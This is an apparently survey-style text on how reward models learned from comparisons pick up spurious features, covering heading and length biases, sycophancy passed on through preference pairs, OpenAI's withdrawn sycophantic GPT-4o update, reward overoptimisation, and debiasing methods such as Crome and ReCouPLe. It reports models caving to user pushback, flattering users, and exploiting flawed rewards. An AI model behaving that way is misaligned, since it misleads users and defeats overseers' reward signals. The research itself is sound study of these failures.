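Geng and colleagues show that a consistent difference between answers can strongly affect a model trained on comparisons. Llama 3.2 3B originally used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After learning to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers instead reduced the average to 4.4. The comparisons indicated that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. More headings were the goal of this experiment, so the increase to 81.1 counts as successful extrapolation, but it would have been a severe failure if headings had merely accompanied better answers.

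When one model C writes every preferred answer and another model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. This reward measures how much more typical an answer is of C than of R. It therefore includes every systematic difference between the models, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

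Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one such difference predicts the labels. If C shows a feature in a share p of its answers and R in a share q, guessing from that feature alone is correct with probability

½ + ½ · |p − q|

For instance, if C uses headings in 80% of its answers and R in 30%, headings alone predict 75% of the labels. More pairs from the same two models do not change this figure.

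The preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models and labelled by a judge. In pairs from two OLMo 2 models, length barely predicted which answer was preferred, but formatting did. On maths questions, a simple classifier given only formatting marks scored 83% at telling preferred from rejected answers, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The score reached 100% for another pair of models.

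When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without adding a judge, the average benchmark gain rose for three of four students. For Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. Mixing sources helps because the better answer is then not always the one with more headings. The gains were still well below those from the judged dataset. The researchers did not directly remove the formatting differences, so the evidence that those differences caused the poor results is indirect.

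### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly released model, adopted delta learning after further imitation of Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the model worse. Pairing Qwen3-32B's answers with worse ones produced a useful signal, but it also passed on one of Qwen3-32B's faults.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. For the 7B version of Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during training on ranked pairs of answers. About half of these pairs ranked an answer by Qwen3-32B above one by Qwen3-0.6B,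 and the larger Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the rankings reversed produced a rate of 0.6%.

Someone reading the pairs would not have noticed the sycophancy. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 contained a factual correction by the user, and the model did not wrongly give in to any of them. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked as most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy. But across 15 pairs of source models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Comparing the source models' behaviour beforehand would therefore have given a better warning than inspecting their answers. Pairs that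 GPT-4.1 selected from 23 models raised the student's rate less than half as much as the full dataset did.

### Reward models trained on easy problems

A reward learned by comparing answers to easy questions is of limited use if it cannot judge answers to hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, training reward models on solutions at levels 1 to 3 and using them to score solutions at levels 4 and 5. These models learned from labels marking steps as correct or incorrect, not from comparisons, but the problem of judging unfamiliar answers is the same.

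Reinforcement learning with such a reward on problems of all levels raised a 7B model's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy problems and from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard ones, where it solved about seven more problems. Training only on easy problems, with a reward for correct final answers, reached 14.1% on the hard ones, so the reward model's judgement of hard solutions added very little.

The reward models were more useful for choosing among finished answers. In programming, a reward model trained on introductory tasks selected the best of 16 programs written by a 34B model. This raised the share of interview-level tasks solved from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%, and the share of competition tasks solved from 0% to 3%.

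*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that language models trained on easy questions gained 70–100% of the benefit of training on hard ones, but that this share may fall when the difference in difficulty is large. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), with a language model as the judge, training on problems whose answers are hard to check gave an average score of 43.4, against 41.2 for problems whose answers are easy to check. This suggests that easy cases are not a full substitute, although problems that are hard to check need not be hard to solve. The arithmetic experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which a reward model had to combine single skills, also had modest success.

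Spurious features also have more influence when problems are unfamiliar. *VeriGate* (2026) reports a mathematics experiment in which wrong solutions with high rewards for their steps were generally longer than those with low rewards.

### Length, formatting and agreement as rewards

The bias towards length already appeared in the summarisation work. When people edited a summary to improve it, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, almost as often as human judges preferred it. When the edit shortened the summary, the model scored it higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

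*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that current reward models typically rely on several such features at once, including length, sycophancy and expressed confidence. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds the number of paragraphs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a test that added a spurious opening phrase to preferred and rejected answers alike, with a probability of 30%. A standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points on benchmarks similar to its training data and by 5.8 points on others.

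Correcting for length is difficult because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy, and more than doubled the error rate on questions where judges preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs that several reward models trained to ignore length score long answers too low.

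### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

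A user who gives a thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it with another, so the rating mixes the answer's quality with the user's mood, the topic and the pleasure of being agreed with. When a user compares two answers to the same question, the user and topic are the same for both, so their effects cancel. The pleasure of being agreed with does not cancel if one answer is more flattering, so comparisons could still have rewarded flattery.

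### How far reward and quality diverge

Stiennon and colleagues measured how predicted reward diverged from human preference by training models with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the original model. As the penalty weakened, judges' preference for the summaries rose and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Under the strongest optimisation, summaries with higher predicted reward tended to be ones people liked less.

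In 2026, Curci and colleagues also found that closer agreement with the training labels can accompany worse results. The rewards implied by DPO agreed with the labels about 27% more often when students trained on pairs from two fixed models than when they trained on the judged dataset from many models. Yet one student, OLMo2-1B-SFT, lost an average of 0.14 points on four benchmarks with the fixed pairs and gained 4.80 with the judged dataset. This happened because the labels from two fixed models were easier to predict without learning what makes an answer good.

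## Testing a learned reward and separating causal from spurious features

High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good policy, so researchers also examine which features a learned reward depends on, compare it with the true reward over a wider range of states, or train a new policy on it. These tests can expose an error, but correcting it requires new comparisons or a further assumption.

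### Return plots and saliency maps

Plots of learned against true return, which Brown and colleagues used for T-REX, show whether the learned reward levels off or falls as behaviour improves, but only for the trajectories plotted. For the reaching arm that learned to spin, a plot of the recordings would have looked nearly perfect, but adding a few trajectories from the spinning policy would have exposed the error. Such a plot should therefore include trajectories from a policy trained on the learned reward.

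The plot also requires the true return. A possible substitute is a ranking that needs no judge, such as the noise-based ranking in D-REX, where more noise is assumed to mean worse behaviour. A reward fails this check if it scores nearly random behaviour above the cloned policy's. But the misidentified rewards of Tien and colleagues would probably have passed, because they correctly ordered most of the recordings, which came from six noise levels.

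A saliency map indicates which inputs the reward depends on. To make one, a program changes one input slightly, or covers one patch of the image, and records how much the predicted reward changes. This can reveal that the reward depends on the on-screen score or the background. It is less useful for finding small errors that grow. In the earlier made-up reward, −distance + 0.02 × speed, a change in distance has 50 times the effect of an equal change in speed, so a saliency map would make speed look negligible, although speed dominates the reward once the arm spins fast. A map would also have shown no problem with the feeding robot's reward, which used the right input in the wrong form.

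### The EPIC distance

If the true reward is available, one can compare it with the learned reward directly, without training a policy. Two rewards can give very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour, so a useful measure has to ignore such differences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed one in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes any part of each reward that cancels along a trajectory and so has no influence on which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between what remains of the two rewards, over a sample of transitions from one state to the next, and converts it to a distance:

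distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. If both rewards depend only on the state, ρ is their correlation over the sampled next states.

The result depends on the sample. Suppose the true reward is −distance, the learned one is −distance + 0.02 × speed, and the sampled distances are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 5, independently of distance, the correlation is 0.999 and the EPIC distance is 0.025, which looks like near-perfect agreement. If speeds instead range from 0 to 200, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the EPIC distance rises to 0.53, although neither reward has changed.

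Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return is lost by optimising the learned reward, even if the physics changes. The limit weakens if the policy often makes transitions that are rare in the sample. EPIC therefore detects an error only if the sample covers the states where the error matters, and it is hard to know in advance which states a policy will visit. EPIC also ignores a constant added to the reward at every step, even though such a constant changes the best policy when the agent controls how long the task lasts.

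### Bayesian reward inference

Bayesian reward inference keeps many rewards that fit the comparisons and checks whether a policy gets similar returns under all of them. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues made this practical for Atari games with a method called Bayesian REX. A neural network first learns features and then stays fixed. The program then samples sets of weights for those features in proportion to their probability given the ranking. A policy's return under each sample is a weighted sum of its feature totals, so a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. A low fifth percentile in a policy's predicted returns is a warning that the policy does poorly under some plausible rewards.

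In the cone example, the walking robot's attempts had equal amounts of progress and time upright, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and only progress mattered. Suppose the weight vector has length 1 and all directions that fit the ranking are equally probable. Standing still for ten units of time, with totals (0, 10), has an average predicted return of 4.5, compared with 2.7 for the best recorded attempt. But the fifth percentile of its predicted return is −5.9, compared with 0.3 for the recorded attempt. A single reward with equal weights would also have scored standing still higher, but without showing this risk.

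This test does not need the true reward, so it can be used more widely than EPIC or return plots. It can still miss an error shared by all the samples. If the fixed network had combined progress and time upright into a single feature, standing still would score highest under every sampled reward, and the bound would be wrong despite its high confidence level. The percentiles also depend on the Bradley–Terry model and the prior over the weights.

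### Training a fresh policy

Many systems update the reward while the policy trains, as Christiano and colleagues did. The policy can then learn good behaviour even if the final reward could not produce that behaviour in a policy trained from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by freezing the final reward, training a new policy on it and measuring that policy's true return.

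On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each. More training improved the original policy but made the fresh policies worse. With 8 million steps, most of the compared clips showed behaviour that was already good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward fitted this behaviour too closely and gave poor guidance to a policy that still moved at random. A reward can thus fail on behaviour worse than its training data, as well as on behaviour beyond it.

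A simpler task shows how such failures can arise. An agent has to stay in one of two rooms, and the original policy rarely visits the other, so the comparisons hardly constrain the reward there. A single network sometimes assigned high rewards to squares in that room. Some fresh policies did much better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging reduced the networks' random errors because these differed between networks, but it would not help if all five had learned to assign a higher reward to the red cube.

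T-REX and D-REX always train a new policy on a fixed reward, so their published results already include this test. The test also exposed the failures that Tien and colleagues found. It needs the true reward only to score the new policy, and a person watching the policy can often judge it instead. If the policy fails, one still has to check whether the reward or the optimiser was at fault. If it succeeds in the original environment, the reward may still depend on a correlation that holds only there, so the test is worth repeating with colours changed or objects moved.

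A failed policy also provides useful data. When a judge compares a spinning arm with one that rests on the target, the comparison adds a feature difference that the recordings lacked.

### What separates two features that always moved together

The walking robot's three attempts cannot separate progress from time upright. The table compares remedies by showing what each kind of additional information would establish.

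| Added information | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts of the same kind | (4, 4) beats (3, 3) | Nothing new |
| A second judge for the same attempts | Another judge also ranks (3, 3) first | Nothing about how either judge weighs the two features |
| An attempt that breaks the pattern | (2, 0) beats (1, 2) | Time upright is worth less than half as much as progress |
| A change to the causal feature alone | (2, 1) beats (1, 1) | Progress is good, but time upright could still matter more |
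| A tie | (1, 1) is as good as (1, 5) | Time upright does not matter |
| A reason | (2, 2) beats (1, 1) "because it went further" | Time upright does not matter, if the reason is complete |
| Prior knowledge | Someone says that time upright is irrelevant | Time upright does not matter, if the person is right |

A tie or a reliable reason narrows down the possible rewards more than a single strict preference does. But someone has to create the missing attempts, obtain the reasons or vouch for the prior knowledge, and practical methods differ mainly in who does this.

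### Complete answers and short answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference data like the results of a medical trial, with the pair of answers as the treatment and the judge's choice as the outcome. If the comparisons never contain some combination of features, they may not show how people would judge that combination, just as a trial that gives a drug only to young patients cannot show how it affects old ones.

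Their condition for avoiding this problem is *latent positivity*, which requires every combination of the hidden factors that influence the judgement to have some chance of occurring. The factors must also determine the reward, and no unmeasured trait of the judges may affect both which answers they see and what they prefer. The labels on observed texts then predict the labels on new texts with the same combination of factors.

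One of their examples concerns complete answers and succinct ones. Complete answers tend to be long, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. Suppose the data contain only complete long answers and incomplete short ones, and judges prefer the former. Writing completeness first and succinctness second, the feature difference is always (1, −1). Consider three possible sets of weights:

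| Weights | Meaning | Advantage in the data | Advantage of a complete short answer over a complete long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Both qualities are good | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Only completeness matters | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | People simply like long answers | 1 | −1 |

All three predict the existing labels equally well, but they differ on the answer most users would presumably want. Comparisons between complete short answers and complete long ones would show which is right. If each of the two rare combinations makes up 1% of the answers and each common one 49%, only about 20 of 1,000 random pairs differ in succinctness alone. The effect of succinctness is then identifiable in principle, but a normal amount of noisy data may be too little to detect it.

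Their other example is topic and tone. People nearly always receive formal answers to questions about work and informal ones to casual questions, so the data would contain almost no informal answers about work. Both answers in a pair have the same topic, but the topic can change which tone people prefer. When features interact like this, the learner needs to see many combinations of them. If the reward is linear, a few well-chosen combinations are enough, as the cone condition shows. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also describe their assumptions as sufficient but not strictly necessary.

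The researchers measured how correlation between features affects reward models for text. They used scores for truthfulness and instruction following from the UltraFeedback dataset and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They trained the reward model on only the texts and the labels, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. They then tested the model on similar data and on data where the two scores were negatively correlated.

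| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Ordinary held-out accuracy fell by less than 2 points as the correlation rose, while accuracy on the reversed data fell by almost 7. The correlation is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, so the problem is realistic. Both features were causal here, so correlation can make a reward weigh two relevant features wrongly, just as it can make a reward credit an irrelevant one.

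A second experiment tested whether a better network design can make up for combinations missing from the training data. Some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the reward model took the labeller's objective as an input. When each group judged only its own type of prompt, none of the three designs reached 55% accuracy on prompts from the other group. The design made a real difference only when the training data included some prompts of the other group's type. The best design, which trained its internal features to carry as little information as possible about which group had judged the answer, made better use of a few such examples.

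### Edited answers and artificial ties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create the missing comparisons with a language model. Their method, Crome, first prompts the model to list the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. Crome labels the better version in each pair as preferred.

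These edits teach the reward to respond to accuracy, for example, but not to ignore length. Crome therefore also takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so the program labels the pair as a tie. For a learned advantage of d, the loss on a tie is

−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

which is smallest at d = 0. If one answer is longer, the reward learns that its length alone deserves no credit. This also works for side effects of the edits. Making an answer clearer may make it longer, and the tie then includes this difference in length. Nobody has to list the spurious features beforehand.

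On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, a Bradley–Terry reward built on Gemma-2-9B averaged 79.1% with standard training and 85.5% with Crome. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). In another test, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from 32 answers to the same prompt, and GPT-4 compared the picks. GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better 44.8% of the time and the standard model's 21.9%, with ties in the remaining cases. Training with edits but no ties did worse than every version with ties, as one would expect from the walking robot example.

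Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, with ideal edits, a program can approximately recover the causal weights, and that the number of edits needed grows only slowly with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that each edit changes exactly one causal attribute and no spurious ones. Real edits often change spurious attributes too, which is one reason for the ties.

The main weakness of Crome is that it relies on a language model to determine what makes an answer good. If the model favours confident or agreeable phrasing, its edits will reinforce that error. The artificial ties can also teach the reward model to ignore length even when it matters, because length may make no difference between two irrelevant answers but still matter between two relevant ones. Crome still outperformed the other methods when Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it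 does not depend on one particular model.

### The judge's reasons

Hwang and colleagues propose ReCouPLe, a method to stop the reward from depending on a cube's colour instead of its size. It records the judge's reason for a preference, such as "the cube is larger", as well as the preference itself.

A fixed language model converts the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network converts each trajectory into a vector φ. The program splits φ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

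φ(along the reason) = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

Each part contributes to the reward. Training requires the first part to explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also requires the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories, so if colour is in the remainder, it cannot influence which trajectory ranks higher.

With camera images and training on all four tasks, accuracy after the colour swap rose from 53% to 96% for picking up and from 59% to 98% for pulling. With numerical scene data, the gains were smaller, and accuracy on pulling fell from 91% to 86%. The method still helped when the judge gave reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. Accuracy on picking up from numerical data was then 78%, compared with 82% when every pair had a reason and 54% for ordinary learning on that task alone.

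The training tasks also helped separate colour from size, because the larger cube was red in some and blue in others, while the reason given was always that it was larger. The network could therefore learn what the tasks had in common. If the larger cube had been red every time, nothing in the training would have tied the word "larger" to size instead of redness. But reversing the colours was not enough without the reasons. With images from only two tasks, ordinary learning scored 17% on picking up after the swap, and the method with reasons scored 71%.

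The reasons in these experiments were also synthetic and always correct. A person may give a plausible reason that did not decide the choice, or mention only one of several that did. The stricter version of the method would then suppress real causes. When the stated reasons vary, Hwang and colleagues recommend the looser version, which only requires the stated reason to account for more of the preference than the remainder does.

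### Recovering the causal part of a representation

A reward model can also try to separate causal from spurious information in its internal representation. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that this is possible under two different sets of assumptions. (This is Ignavier Ng, not the Andrew Ng who worked on inverse reinforcement learning.)

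In the first case, someone has measured the spurious attribute, such as the length of each answer. The theorem assumes that the text preserves all the hidden factors behind it and that the spurious ones depend on the measured attribute. A program that models the data correctly can then recover all the factors statistically independent of that attribute, though perhaps in a transformed form. The reward model uses only those factors.

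Independence is a strong requirement. If longer answers in the data are usually more complete, completeness is not independent of length. It then falls under the theorem's definition of a spurious factor, and the reward model does not use it. So the result does not separate a causal feature from a measured attribute that always moved with it, because it assumes the two are independent.

The second theorem replaces the measured attribute with several labellers. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and the program recovers the factors that all of them use. These are the causal factors if every labeller uses every causal factor and no spurious factor influences them all. If all labellers shared a preference for length, the program could not distinguish it from a genuine value. The theorem also requires the factors to vary in every direction, so it does not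 apply to data like the walking robot's three attempts.

Ng and colleagues tested only the case with a measured attribute. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers much more often than incorrect ones during training. They then varied how often the phrase accompanied correct answers in the test data and recorded the lowest accuracy. Their method scored 63%, a standard reward model 47% and random scores 49%. In a test based on shoe reviews, where positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones size, the figures were 60%, 31% and 49%. The method removed much of the harm from the spurious features, but 60% accuracy is still not much better than guessing.

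*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation into two parts and predicts the reward from the first, without needing a measured attribute. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from the other part, and training changes that part until the prediction fails. The program must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, and a penalty keeps the first part from storing unnecessary information.

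In the earlier test with a spurious opening phrase, this method lost 1.7 points on benchmarks similar to its training data and 1.1 on others, while the standard model lost 11.4 and 5.8. Language models trained on the method's rewards solved 89.6% of problems from unfamiliar mathematics benchmarks, compared with 83.1% for those trained on standard rewards.

But the method does not directly test whether a feature is causal. Training drives everything that predicts the preference out of the second part, including spurious features, and the penalty only favours a compact prediction. In the phrase test, the data helped to separate causal from spurious features because the phrase did not always match the preference. It opened 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones, so both answers or neither had it in 32% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in another 4%. If the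 phrase had opened every preferred answer and no rejected one, the most compact prediction would have used the phrase alone.

### Choosing what to ask next

A learner with access to a judge can request the comparisons it lacks. In the study of the agent that carries a glass of water, Chen and colleagues select recordings by *information gain*, which is how much the judge's answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. Their algorithm, IMPEC, then has the judge place the chosen recording in a ranking of all the earlier ones. This takes a few comparisons, like looking up a word in a dictionary, and the algorithm infers the remaining comparisons from the recording's place in the ranking.

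On the grid with lava, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation from 12.8 to 2.0, because fewer of the five rewards assigned value to calm water. It had the highest average on five of six tasks, but the statistical evidence is weak because there were only five runs per task. Choosing individual pairs by information gain did not reliably help. On the simplest task, it averaged 7.3, compared with 12.9 for random choice.

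IMPEC can choose only among existing recordings. If no recorded agent ever stopped away from the goal, no question about the recordings could separate calm water from success. Because IMPEC infers many comparisons from one placement, a single mistaken answer can also put a recording in the wrong place and produce many wrong labels.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that a person failed to teach. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup may keep it upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a policy does or does not attend to it. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot, the person may not care about it or may not have been attending to it, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.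 A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature produced better rewards than asking for more demonstrations or showing what the robot had learned so far. The improvement was small, 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards, and required giving extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations. Without it, the new demonstrations lowered the result by 0.017.

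Measuring how much each feature varies on its own does not show whether two features are correlated. If the cup is always both upright and far from the laptop, both features vary little and both appear well taught, even if the person attended to only one. The method finds neglected features, but it can mistake a spurious feature that is correlated with a causal one for part of the goal, and only the language model's filter might remove it.

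In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons, which take less physical effort than demonstrations. The program keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and gives features that are probably irrelevant weights close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so when the program selects pairs by information gain, it selects ones that differ in those features. The robot also tells the person which feature to consider.

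In simulations with one or two neglected features, the policies chosen after five comparisons were on average 13% better than those chosen using standard information gain. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more. The program had the correct list of neglected features in that study. In the simulations, it had to infer the list, and it sometimes discarded information about a feature that the person had taught well and needed more comparisons to recover it.

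Directing the judge's attention to one feature at a time also hides how they weigh features against each other. A person who considers only the distance to the laptop does not show how much of that distance they would give up to keep the cup upright. In simulations where only one feature was neglected, the results with explanations improved at first and then declined. Later questions therefore have to cover several features at once, but the researchers have not yet tested when to make that change.
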